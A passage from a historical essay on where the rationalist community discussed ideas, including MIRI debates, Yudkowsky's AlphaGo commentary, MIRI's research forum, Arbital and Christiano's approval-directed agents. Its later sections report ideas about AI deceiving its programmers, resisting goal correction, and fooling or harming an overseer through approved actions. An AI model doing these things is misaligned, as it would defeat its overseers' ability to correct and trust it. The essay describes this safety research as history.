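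Tarn and a MIRI employee called Robby then joined in, and the conversation became, in Alexander's words, "kind of confusing". The three of them argued that outreach had been one of MIRI's main purposes, so getting famous people to talk about AI risk was a success in itself, much as a popular film was for Al Gore's climate campaign. Researchers had noticed too, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook spent three pages on the possibility that AI could end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky. As for the missing mathematics papers, MIRI had only turned to mathematics in 2013.

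su3su2u1 remembered talks from before 2013 in which the institute had described friendly AI research as its primary purpose. They did not think donors should support an organisation with a poor record because it looked as if it might be changing. The mission statement that MIRI's defenders quoted, from its 2008 website, partly supports su3su2u1, because it lists research before education and outreach. But the change of course does go some way to excuse the lack of citations for the mathematics. MIRI had announced it only eighteen months earlier, which is not long to prove a result, get it through peer review and wait for other people to use it.

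The discussion narrowed to why the citations were missing. Alexander and his allies suggested that no journal existed for MIRI's earlier work on how AI might develop, and that few people outside a handful of groups had any reason to cite it. Robby added that MIRI was short of staff, that it wanted a science writer to turn results into publishable papers, and that Yudkowsky was very slow at formal academic writing.

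Some members of an older New York rationalist group were more combative. They argued that academics waste their time chasing publications, and that MIRI was lucky to have donors who let it avoid this. Alexander had some sympathy, because his own study of a psychiatric questionnaire would have taken two hours without the weeks of forms and compulsory courses. The argument is weaker for mathematics, where writing a result up properly is partly a way of finding out whether it is true. A research mathematician who commented on Slate Star Codex wrote that a surprising number of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document.

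su3su2u1 felt that the others had missed the point. They did not want MIRI to collect citations for prestige. If outreach was meant to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, citations were the direct measure of whether they were doing so, and endorsements from celebrities were at best a means to that end. su3su2u1 also quoted two people whom MIRI's supporters respected. Holden Karnofsky had complained that MIRI's staff seemed more focused on LessWrong posts and similar activities than on its stated goals. Paul Christiano doubted that MIRI was much better prepared than mainstream researchers would be for the technical problems of AI. This was awkward for Alexander, who had offered a result by Christiano and others as evidence of MIRI's good work.

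By the end, the participants partly agreed that MIRI had publicised AI risk well but had done badly at getting results published and cited. They still disagreed about whether its weak publication record was a failure or normal for a small organisation in a new field. Alexander saw little in the exchange to change his opinion of MIRI. Even so, an argument that began with an insult had produced a fairly precise question about what MIRI should count as success.

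Readers could follow the argument because Alexander had edited it heavily. He numbered the points, summarised each round and let su3su2u1 have the last word before his own conclusion, but he was also one of the people arguing. The blog post then drew 344 comments outside Tumblr, and one of the New York group made her case on her own blog.

### Fiction and a hostile reader

Tumblr's writers both wrote fiction and argued about it. nostalgebraist's serial novels included *Floornight* and *The Northern Caves*. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel was the most contentious book. su3su2u1's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* went through it chapter by chapter and gave it 1.5 stars out of five. su3su2u1 liked some of Yudkowsky's changes to the original plot and often found the action scenes fun to read. Their main complaint was that a story meant to teach science got most of its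 science wrong.

In an early chapter, for example, Harry sees a teacher turn into a cat. He protests that she has violated the conservation of energy, and that giving this up would destroy unitarity, a principle of quantum mechanics. su3su2u1 replied that unitarity means roughly that the probabilities of all possible outcomes keep adding up to one, while energy is conserved because the laws of physics stay the same over time. su3su2u1 was right that physics could therefore keep unitarity without conserving energy. The teacher had also just broken the conservation of energy by levitating Harry's father, which Harry had found an anticlimax.

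The review also took up nostalgebraist's objection that Harry's snap conclusions keep turning out to be correct, even though his priors should be worthless in a magical world. He formed those priors, his estimates of how likely things were before any new evidence, when he thought magic did not exist. "Worthless" is probably too strong, since his knowledge of people would still apply to wizards. But the objection is serious, because the novel was supposed to show readers how to reason this way.

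Admirers of the book found the sneering hard to read. But one LessWrong member defended the reviews, saying that though snarky, they correctly identified scientific errors, and argued that loyalty to Yudkowsky should not affect how readers responded to criticism of the novel.

Midway through the review, su3su2u1 urged the novel's fans not to donate to MIRI and again compared its output with a physics student's. Readers who came for the jokes about Harry would not have found Alexander's or Robby's answers in the review.

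### Arguments that kept coming back

Most of the Tumblr users around the rationalists had no particular interest in MIRI. *Sociology of Tumblr* (2014), a question on the advice site Ask MetaFilter, describes "social justice tumblr" as made up mostly of activists for very small minorities, such as transgender and asexual people. It also describes a "call-out culture", in which users reblogged a post to accuse its writer, usually bluntly, of ignorance or bigotry.

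Rationalists came to these disputes believing that people should be able to defend their opinions with evidence and should look for counterarguments. In the Slate Star Codex post *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), Alexander described how this otherwise good rule went wrong. The same arguments recurred so often on rationalist Tumblr that he had made a joke calendar of them. Some people who saw it thought the community really should be ashamed, and on reflection he agreed.

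He distinguished between discussions he joined because he wanted to and those he joined because he felt he had to. He felt he had to when somebody had insulted his friends, seemed to be convincing people he respected, or was trying to make his views too embarrassing to hold in public. People who argue in self-defence are unlikely to admit they are partly wrong, and their hostility makes the other side feel it has to defend itself too.

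The burden was also uneven. Alexander imagined a hundred people who were not transgender for every person who was. If each of the hundred asked about chromosomes and gender only once, out of honest curiosity, each transgender person would hear the question a hundred times on average. Someone who refused to answer yet again could look as if they had no answer.

Alexander recognised the feeling from conversations about AI, in which well-meaning people would tell him that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that making paperclips was silly and choose compassion instead. (Making paperclips is a standard example of a worthless goal that an AI might pursue.) He wanted to tell them to look it up, since somebody must have raised the point in fifty years of thinking about machine ethics. But he knew this was the same reply as "read the Sequences", which many newcomers to LessWrong had resented.

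A LessWrong member who referred a newcomer to earlier discussion could at least link to the right essay. One commenter on Slate Star Codex complained that being told to search the archives was always a huge pain, and wanted an index of the arguments on both sides. Earlier answers were especially hard to find on Tumblr, because the best one might be on a branch of a thread that the newcomer had never seen.

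By March 2016 Alexander was increasingly giving up debate on social media, in comments and on forums. He preferred to read a good book or a long blog post by someone he disagreed with, then discuss it privately with one or two people. He had often seen terrible discussions become productive once they moved to email, where nobody was performing for an audience. Moving to private discussion probably improved his own arguments, but other people could no longer learn from them. Meanwhile people who simply wanted to mock rationalists had a Reddit forum, r/SneerClub, which the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to August 2015.

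### AI risk, and what survives

Alexander gave the discussion of AI risk as one of his examples of how rude people were on Tumblr. According to him, people who doubted that AI was a big problem also insisted on calling anyone who worried about it a brainwashed science fiction fan.

The exchange about MIRI was much better than that, but it was about the organisation's record and hardly touched on whether advanced AI was dangerous. When Alexander published it on Slate Star Codex, he asked readers not to argue about the danger in the comments, but to read an introduction first and then take their views to LessWrong's open thread. He had started his own blog more than a year and a half earlier, but still treated LessWrong as the place for that discussion.

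On this evidence, Tumblr's main contribution to the subject was outside criticism. su3su2u1 made MIRI's supporters say what they thought the institute had achieved and how anyone could tell. There may also have been more technical discussions, but the surviving record consists largely of threads Alexander chose to copy.

su3su2u1 deleted their account not long after February 2016. The review of Yudkowsky's novel survives on the website of Dan Luu, who notes that hosting it is not an endorsement. su3su2u1's side of the MIRI argument survives in Alexander's quotations, but he merged many of his own replies with Tarn's and Robby's, so a reader often can't tell which of the three made a point. On their wiki page about LessWrong's history, Deku-shrub and colleagues include the site's Tumblr users in a list of places where the community was still active, without describing what they did there.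 Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* has rationalist Tumblr on its list of subjects still to be covered.

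## Facebook as a place for discussion

Facebook users could delete any comment on their own wall, the page where their posts appeared, and block whoever had written it. Tumblr users, by contrast, could not stop a critic from copying a post and mocking it in front of a new audience. Raymond Arnold, a long-standing LessWrong member, thought Facebook's controls helped. In *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*, written in January 2017 while members were trying to revive the forum, he observed that lots of great conversations happened on Facebook with little effort, and that the owner of a wall could delete comments "with abandon" when somebody became annoying. He didn't think the comments on LessWrong were very good, which he found a bit demotivating.

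LessWrong had switched off downvoting the month before, and one person who replied to Arnold badly missed it. Another argued that removing bad posts does more than reduce their share of a site's content. If that share falls from half to 30 per cent, some people who had given up on the site will start visiting again, and they may write something good. The owner of a Facebook wall could remove poor material alone in a few seconds, while LessWrong needed many voters or a moderator to do it.

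### An easier place to write

The fullest defence of Facebook is *On Social Spaces* (2017), a post on the blog Particular Virtue that began as a Facebook comment. Its author doubted they would have had the idea otherwise. Commenting on Facebook meant typing in a small box and pressing Enter, while blogging meant typing in a large box and pressing a button marked "publish", which the author called a scary word. The author found Facebook conversations more like talking at a party and credited them with improving several important friendships.

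Facebook appealed to people partly because real names let them find their friends. The same author thought Tumblr was also good for casual conversation but often lonely, because its users went by pseudonyms and were hard to find. In reply to Arnold's post, one member said that people who write in public under their own names risk being misread by a stranger or an enemy, and have to keep wondering how that might happen. The member added that if people use pseudonyms, the reputation they earn for being right does not help them in the rest of their lives. The member's ideal was a closed space that did not require real names. Facebook required them, but it let people choose who could see each post.

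Rationalists' audience was also already on Facebook. After LessWrong's relaunch, members argued about why Yudkowsky had not just started a blog and shared the links on Facebook. One member answered that people scanning Facebook rarely click through, so even when rationalists did write blog posts, the main discussion often took place under the Facebook link. Another suggested posting the full text in both places, which would have preserved the essays but left most of the replies on Facebook.

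### Yudkowsky's page

Although Yudkowsky's page had more regular readers than LessWrong in the 2016 survey, fewer people read it at all.

| | Yudkowsky's Facebook page | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read it regularly | 325 | 239 |
| Read it sometimes | 316 | 642 |
| Read it rarely or almost never | 498 | 809 |
| Never read it, or had never heard of it | 612 | 84 |

About a third of respondents had never read Yudkowsky's Facebook page, and 251 of them didn't know it existed. LessWrong was still the site that nearly everybody had at least looked at. Yudkowsky had a loyal audience on Facebook, but he could not assume that the rest of the community had seen what he wrote there.

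LessWrong members remembered that he preferred Facebook partly because he could block people who wanted to score points against him. One member doubted that LessWrong would have accepted an author with that much control, however wise and benevolent. The objection has some force, because an author who can delete tiresome comments can also delete good criticism, and later readers won't know it was there. A contributor to *Meta-tations on Moderation*, a later LessWrong thread, was bothered by comments that were acceptable but not worth most readers' attention, and felt that deleting them would be too mean. The rebuilt LessWrong nevertheless let authors delete comments on their own posts and ban particular users from all of their posts, according to *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*.

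### The commentary on AlphaGo

Two of Yudkowsky's posts from 2016 are about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in January that its program had beaten the European champion five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook on 27 January that people sometimes asked him about signs that little time was left before advanced AI, and that this was one, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or robotic cars. The method worried him more than the victory, because people play Go largely by intuition, and neural networks, programs that learn from examples, now seemed able to acquire something similar. LessWrong members argued about his view in *How big a deal is this?*, where one rejected the idea that he treated everything as evidence that AI risk was near.

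In March AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky wrote a longer commentary after AlphaGo's second win and posted it on Facebook while the program was winning the third game. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, republished the text on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016).

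Some professional commentators had thought that Lee was ahead in the first two games and that AlphaGo took the lead only later. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily all along and that the professionals had misread the board. AlphaGo picked moves for their probability of winning, regardless of the margin. A human player might be tempted by a move with an 80 per cent chance of a twenty-point win, because a big lead is reassuring. AlphaGo would instead play a move with a 90 per cent chance of a half-point win, and the board would go on looking even.

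Yudkowsky used AlphaGo's play to illustrate how more powerful AI might behave. A program that pursues a goal very effectively may lack features that people assumed any good solution would have, as AlphaGo had apparently given up the visible lead. He argued that an observer who thinks move X is best, but sees AlphaGo play Y, should conclude that they have misjudged X or Y. He compared people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes to those who think they can find a profitable pattern in share prices just by looking at them. He would predict the behavior of a clever paperclip-making AI in the same way, by asking which action leads to the most paperclips and ignoring any personality it might seem to have.

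People may see a superior strategy without understanding it. Yudkowsky imagined someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might understand evaporating water, because sweat works that way, but they would dismiss a diagram of an air conditioner as nonsense, since they knew nothing about how pressure affects heat. He thought people might similarly fail to recognise a strong move by AlphaGo even after seeing it played, and that the gap in understanding would be much wider in the real world, whose rules nobody fully knows.

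The most alarming of these ideas was that people facing something smarter than themselves may not realise anything is wrong until they have lost. Yudkowsky did not think AlphaGo was concealing its strength, since it had trained by playing against itself and probably contained no model of human beings. But he expected that a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to deceive its programmers about its abilities once it detected that its goals differed from theirs.

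Yudkowsky also counted DeepMind's success at Go as evidence for his side of an old argument with Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest. In 2008 Yudkowsky had remarked that AI companies did not trade components with one another, and Hanson had replied that they would as the technology improved. DeepMind had now overtaken every other Go program with its own design and, as far as Yudkowsky knew, without help from the companies that sold such programs. This is fair evidence against Hanson's prediction, but Go is a narrow test, because a project needs to know much less to win a board game with fixed rules than to outdo a whole economy. DeepMind had also reused a well-known search technique and trained part of an earlier version on a large collection of human games.

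AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, playing strangely. Yudkowsky added notes to the text, admitting that the loss at least partly invalidated it. The earlier games might have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method, and he now described the program as probably "superhuman with bugs". He thought machines might remain mostly better than people, but with flaws people can exploit, for longer than he had supposed, and he acknowledged that MIRI had not studied that situation in much detail. He argued that his remarks about machines whose mistakes nobody can see still applied to chess, where programs had been far beyond human players for years.

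AlphaGo won the match by four games to one. Yudkowsky had tweeted during the first game that a three-to-two result would surprise him most. DeepMind had fixed the match date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had just reached Lee's level by then.

### Who could read it

A public Facebook post could reach people well outside the rationalist community, at least while its subject was in the news. In *AlphaGo vs Humans* (2016), Om Malik, a writer and investor in San Francisco, called this post one of the best pieces on the importance of the match. He linked to the Facebook original a day before the Future of Life Institute's copy appeared.

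The institute did not copy the Facebook comments, so readers of its version can't tell who replied to Yudkowsky or whether anyone caught him in a mistake. His January post also survives as a copy, which a reader later pasted into a comment on LessWrong.

LessWrong's own thread on the match, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, still has its replies, and some bear directly on Yudkowsky's argument. One member had heard from DeepMind's team that AlphaGo played for the probability of winning, and noted that this made its games look closer than they were. Another, who had watched the first two games, reported that Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated on them, expected Lee to win the first until Lee resigned. That supports Yudkowsky. But a third member recalled that another professional, Myungwan Kim, had been fairly sure of AlphaGo's victory well before the end of a game, and had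 even guessed that it gave away about a point and a half because it was going to win anyway. So at least some professionals recognized AlphaGo's strength better than Yudkowsky suggested.

People in the same thread also calculated Lee's chances of a comeback after he had lost twice. If the players were equally strong, he had a 12.5 per cent chance of winning the remaining three games (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who began with no idea of their relative strength and learned from the two losses would put it at 5 per cent.

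Another member asked whether Yudkowsky had been wrong to bet against neural networks and whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Someone replied that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage in building AI because it had few resources and needed a design that it could predictably make safe. Yudkowsky would have been a natural person to answer, but he was discussing the match with his own readers on Facebook. People had to follow both sites to see both conversations, and readers of one might not hear of the other.

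### Groups

Facebook groups gave people a shared page that did not belong to one writer. In the 2016 survey, the LessWrong group had slightly more active members than "rationalist Facebook", the looser network of people who read one another's walls, and some people probably used both. Effective altruists and people interested in AI safety had groups too. Some groups were open to everyone, others admitted only approved members, and secret groups did not appear in searches. This makes it hard to say how large the private groups were, let alone what their members discussed.

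Arnold complained that LessWrong's intellectual projects were largely cut off from effective altruists, who he thought could really use them. Facebook made such contact easier, since someone with friends in both movements could reach them with one post. But that post also reached relatives and old classmates, who might have quite different ideas about how to argue.

### The case against Facebook

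In April 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, urged rationalists to abandon Facebook for most purposes. He objected above all to the News Feed, in which Facebook's software selects and ranks posts for each user. People couldn't be sure they had seen everything their friends had written, yet they assumed that anything important had reached everyone. Some assumed it had reached Mowshowitz even after he had told them several times that he never looked at Facebook. After a week away, people could scroll back through Twitter in order, but catching up on Facebook took a great deal of time. He thought the feed was designed to keep people checking it.

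Mowshowitz's other main argument was that anything still worth reading in a week should go on a blog, where others could find it, refer to it and build on it. Readers could follow the blogs with an RSS reader, a program that collects new posts from many sites and records which ones the user has read. He recommended email for news that particular friends needed to know. He would keep Facebook for events, contact details and messages. He also accepted its use for linking to one's own writing elsewhere, though he thought people should feel bad about doing so.

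Facebook's poor search was already causing trouble. A friend of one LessWrong member wanted to show someone a post from the member's wall, but couldn't easily find it and gave up. Friends-only posts were even worse as sources, because a reader with the exact address might not have permission to open them.

Some people refused to use Facebook. In the comments on *LessWrong 2.0*, a reader who had been to several meetups in Paris objected to Facebook's part in global surveillance and to a company's private platform replacing the open internet. This reader liked having essays, news and meetups in one place and probably wouldn't bother with separate replacements. Another participant, trying to judge whether LessWrong had become more mathematical, admitted that other members might have good evidence on Facebook, which this participant would have missed. A third pointed out that Facebook required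 no programming, but that anyone who disliked how it worked could only leave. LessWrong's members had little more influence over their own site's software at the time.

A reply to Arnold suggested automatically copying Facebook comments onto LessWrong as a compromise. The blogger Jeff Kaufman already displayed them under his posts. Another member preferred to keep as much discussion as possible out of closed sites, and the person who suggested the copying answered that "we will definitely lose that war". Someone else objected that Reddit and Hacker News were open to search engines and still had plenty of good discussion.

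*On Social Spaces* replied to Mowshowitz's appeal two days later. Its author agreed that Facebook was evil and a bad place for anything that took time to think about, but saw its poor search as an advantage. The author thought some remarks were worth making to friends but not worth preserving, and didn't want a conservative uncle to find theirs within ten minutes or a hostile stranger to find them ten years later. The author also argued that half-formed thoughts needed a safe place to develop before they were ready for a blog.

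Mowshowitz replied in the comments that he respected the choice to use Facebook for casual and private conversation, since nothing better existed. But he considered any post visible to hundreds or thousands of people public, and except in small secret groups, he would write nothing there that he wouldn't say in an open forum. The author conceded part of this and explained that they posted mostly to a chosen list of friends.

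The two arguments are compatible if Facebook is only for conversation that nobody will need again. But Yudkowsky's AlphaGo commentary was clearly something people would need again, as was much of what Arnold had in mind. Arnold wondered whether LessWrong could host the big ideas while people developed them somewhere more casual. But readers often learn what is wrong with an idea from the replies, which would still get lost under that arrangement.

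Mowshowitz and his critic also disagreed about why people stayed. In a later essay, *Response To (Marginal Revolution)*, Mowshowitz attributed this largely to network effects: people use a site because the people they want to talk to are on it. *On Social Spaces* argues that friends will readily move if the alternative is better. The author's friends had switched to the messaging service Telegram, at first for its custom stickers, and stayed because it worked well. The author had also persuaded a number of rationalists to leave Tumblr for a social network called Diaspora, but they soon went back because it was buggy. Then twenty or thirty people joined a party chat on Signal, a secure messaging service. Whenever anyone changed phones, everybody else received a security notice, and for a time each message arrived at least four times. Some people who tried to leave kept getting notifications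 until they deleted the app.

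## Where technical alignment research was discussed

Much of the research that MIRI took up in 2013 was mathematical work on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Few people on Facebook or LessWrong could follow it, although anybody could follow Yudkowsky's Facebook commentary on AlphaGo, which contained no mathematics. From late 2014, the people working on alignment moved many of their discussions to small sites they had built or chosen for the purpose.

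### Papers, workshops and a closed mailing list

MIRI worked on its problems at small workshops and published the results publicly as papers and blog posts. Some later users of its forum had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and others had posted on LessWrong. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) gives this history and sorts MIRI's open problems into six topics, each with its own paper.

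One topic was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, the millionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but someone who hasn't computed it can only guess, and the theory has no good account of such guesses. Another topic was corrigibility. An AI is less likely to achieve its goal if somebody changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even when its developers are trying to fix their own mistake.

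In *Welcome!* (2014), Benja Fallenstein explained that MIRI hadn't written up several of its results because a stand-alone report would need a lot of background to explain why anyone should want them. If MIRI had somewhere to post the results, people who already knew the background could read them sooner.

### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

Fallenstein's post introduced a new forum, which did not yet have a name. Anyone could read it, but only invited people could post or comment. Fallenstein wrote that Friendly AI research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong, and that it would be the only topic on the new forum. One of the first planned posts was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The original AIXI cannot represent a world that contains another agent as powerful as itself, but MIRI had a variant that could. Another planned post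 was about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and how to build one with no incentive to manipulate people into becoming easier to predict.

MIRI opened the forum to outside contributors on 18 March 2015, according to *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Outsiders could sign in with a Facebook account and submit links to work they had published elsewhere. A link was visible only to members until two of them had liked it. People who submitted good original work could become members. At first, anyone who refused to use Facebook, as some LessWrong readers did, could not apply.

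*New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the announcement on LessWrong, gave another reason for leaving. Academics whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory. The new forum's rules excluded human rationality, effective altruism, existential risk, and recent advances in AI and machine learning. The last exclusion so astonished one LessWrong member that they refused to join what they called an "anti-rationalist ivory tower".

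This critic thought that theory and practice usually advance together. They wrote that software at Google or Facebook was probably recommending whisky advertisements to alcoholics. In their view, learning to build a simple recommendation system that respected its creators' values would help people immediately, and might teach researchers more about the larger problem than a question chosen for its theoretical interest. The critic also expected real AI to be a jumble of special techniques that bore little resemblance to AIXI.

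A MIRI researcher replied that the problem should be easier to solve for a machine with unlimited computing power, and that it was hard to say much about real machines before making progress on that version. As a precedent, the researcher cited Alan Turing, who developed the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed such a computer nearly a century before Turing. Their views were closer than this exchange suggests. The MIRI researcher was studying for a master's degree in AI, drew on machine learning in their work, and thought a small demonstration of an AI learning people's values would be on topic.

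The organisers softened the rules after these complaints. They replaced "recent advances" in AI with "general advances", and dropped a ban on topics that nobody could yet formalise. The people who had persuaded them were writing on LessWrong, where they could post without an invitation. The critic's other complaint, that there was nowhere to discuss practical AI safety, remained unresolved.

There was little discussion on the forum itself. The figures below come from GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong that now lists the forum's old posts alongside LessWrong's own. They cover posts listed for mid-December 2015, the following week and the end of the month, and may include a few comments added later.

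| Post | Where it appeared | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| *A sketch of a value-learning sovereign* (Jessica Taylor) | forum | 15 |
| *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty* (Scott Garrabrant) | forum | 8 |
| *Benford Test with Gaps* (Scott Garrabrant) | forum | 2 |
| *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* (Vanessa Kosoy) | forum | 2 |
| *MIRIx Israel, Meeting summary* | LessWrong | 1 |
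| *Introducing OpenAI* (a link) | LessWrong | 49 |
| Open thread, 21 to 27 December | LessWrong | 233 |

The open thread is a poor comparison because people used it for small talk. The summary from MIRIx Israel, a local group that met to work on MIRI's problems, is a better one because it was technical, and it got only one comment on LessWrong. The low numbers probably had more to do with the subject than the site. An early commenter on Fallenstein's post had expected this and warned members not to be discouraged by silence, because mathematical proposals take longer to write and digest.

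Outsiders could still submit criticism. In July 2017, according to GreaterWrong's listing, one submitted a link to nostalgebraist's Tumblr criticisms of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The link drew 17 comments, more than any of the four forum posts in the table.

### Christiano's blog

Paul Christiano developed the main alternative to MIRI's approach on his Medium blog, AI Control. He was a graduate student for most of this time. He received his doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to Filan (2021), and then went to work on alignment at the AI company OpenAI.

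Christiano was the only person who posted on the blog. He published a design there, looked for its weaknesses and revised it in later posts. He mostly asked how to build safe systems using machine learning, which MIRI's forum had ruled out as a subject except where it bore on safety theory. In a 2016 LessWrong thread on AlphaGo, one member said Christiano's approach was the only alternative to MIRI's they knew of that anyone had developed much, and linked to Medium to show people what it was.

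### Arbital

Yudkowsky wanted a better place for explanations than a blog or a forum. In the summer of 2014 he described the idea to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who looked into similar projects, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and declined. In January 2015, Andreev had no better idea for a company and changed his mind. He tells the story in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky designed the site, Arbital, and Andreev wrote the code.

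Arbital's team planned to solve five problems, roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma. Arbital would start as a better Wikipedia, with each page explaining a single concept. Authors would mark which other concepts a page required and which it taught, so that the software could build each reader a course based on what they already knew. A page could also have several "lenses", versions of the same explanation for different audiences. Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on how Arbital would work.

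Arbital's team cared most about AI safety, but they thought a site on that subject written mostly by Yudkowsky would never win general acceptance, so they later concentrated on mathematics. Andreev opened a private version of Arbital for MIRI at the end of 2015, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it. Andreev later regretted not moving the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to Arbital at that point, because he could easily have reached its members.

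Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016. Everybody they asked liked the idea of intuitive explanations of mathematics, but hardly anyone wanted to write them. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem. The team spent months refining the system of required concepts with only about 30 pages to test it on. In August they raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time the three programmers decided to stop building the site to his instructions, because they couldn't predict what he would want next and he wasn't in the office every day.

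They turned to discussion instead. The new design centred on claims, which were pages that each stated one proposition. Readers could vote on a claim by giving a probability or a degree of agreement. Several bloggers could use the same claim in different essays, and the votes and arguments about it would collect in one place. This was a sensible response to the dispersal, since it would have let writers keep their own space while readers shared a discussion.

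Arbital's notice about the plan came after Anna Salamon appealed in late 2016 for the community to have one main place to talk again. According to the notice, the team did not explicitly aim to replace LessWrong, but would probably import LessWrong's archives if the members decided to move. Growth would be slow and by invitation, to protect quality.

Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. When he came back he no longer believed in the discussion plan, but Rogstad and Zolayvar still did. Salamon mediated the dispute, and Rogstad and Zolayvar left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on Arbital 2.0, which he described as "Tumblr for mathematicians". He emailed more than a hundred mathematics bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies, but burned out again with the software about 70 per cent finished. By January 2018 he was closing the company and handing its software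 to MIRI.

Andreev blamed the failure on people wanting good explanations and debates to exist but not doing the work. Readers of his progress report, *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), had a simpler explanation, that he had never really let anybody in. New users could only propose comments, which the page's owner then had to approve. One reader had been waiting for Arbital "to stop pushing me away and start pulling people in". Andreev conceded that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, but said that even the people they had approached, who already blogged a great deal and were excited about the site, contributed little.

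In 2016, one of Andreev's colleagues asked someone to write about mathematics for Arbital. In a later comment on the postmortem, that person contrasted Arbital with Math StackExchange, a site for mathematical questions, where they found writing almost too addictive. Somebody there asked a question, they answered it, and the asker thanked them. On Arbital they would have had to choose a topic, imagine a reader and depend on neighbouring pages they hadn't checked, all for little personal credit. More openness would have brought in more people, but most of them would have faced the same drawbacks.

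One of the developers who rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 had put off starting for several months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the same problems.

Volunteers preserved most of Arbital's text. *Arbital scrape* (2019) announced an unofficial copy, and in a comment there a contributor recalled asking for the site's data and being told that it was too difficult. A second copy, *Arbital scrape v2*, followed because the original site had become "unusably slow". In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved the public pages to LessWrong, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), lenses and claims still work, but the system of required concepts is available only on the old pages.

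### Approval-directed agents

Some of Arbital's best discussion took place in December 2015, long before the team began working on discussion, in comments on Yudkowsky's pages and on copies of Christiano's blog posts. It concerned a design that Christiano had first published on Medium about a year earlier.

The post, which survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each possible action *a*, Arthur estimates *V*(*a*), the rating Hugh would give the action itself if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, but he doesn't have to rate anything in practice because Arthur predicts his ratings. In a later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compared this with a goal-directed agent, which uses a function *U* to score outcomes and picks the action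 that leads to the highest expected score.

In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, even if it can see a stronger one that Hugh wouldn't understand. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is less able. Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer to fix this. The imagined Hugh could have hours to think, a team of assistants and the advice of earlier AI systems, and he could improve along with Arthur.

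In exchange, Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm. If programmers give a powerful goal-directed agent a slightly wrong *U*, it has a reason to hide the problem and resist attempts to fix it. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice.

Christiano suggested that Hugh's ratings should penalise a disaster heavily and excessive caution only slightly. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying put in either case, Arthur stays put.

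Yudkowsky's objections are in the comments on his page *Task-directed AGI*. The page is about a different design, an AI that carries out limited orders and checks with people as it goes. Yudkowsky called it a genie, a term he took from Nick Bostrom. Christiano argued that asking people about everything would soon become impractical, and proposed a "pseudo-genie". Where the genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie would usually predict the answer and act on it, and would ask only occasionally. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if the genie would have failed too or if the prediction was wrong. He added that, with a sensible human, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong, because it doesn't take a subtle theory of human values to predict that people won't give orders that get them killed.

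Yudkowsky's main objection was that an approval-directed agent could kill its overseer, Hugh, without making a wrong prediction. If the agent searches hard enough for actions Hugh would approve of, it may find one that kills him and correctly predict that he would approve it by mistake. Yudkowsky added that describing a useful AI that never killed anyone unless it got a fact wrong would solve Friendly AI in principle, so Christiano could not just assume this as one step of an argument.

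Christiano had anticipated part of this in his original Medium post, where he admitted that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rated highly only because he misunderstood them. He proposed making Arthur's reasoning approval-directed as well. Arthur would take each step in its thinking because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh would not approve of looking for ways to fool him. On Arbital, Christiano added that the pseudo-genie predicts what a person would order and does not search for plans that will pass inspection. He agreed that something might go wrong if anyone built a system that optimised its plans to get past the overseer.

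This reply works well for the pseudo-genie but less well for Arthur as first defined, since Arthur does compare every available action by its predicted rating. The defense then depends on whether engineers can make the internal steps approval-directed too, which Christiano had listed as probably his most important open question.

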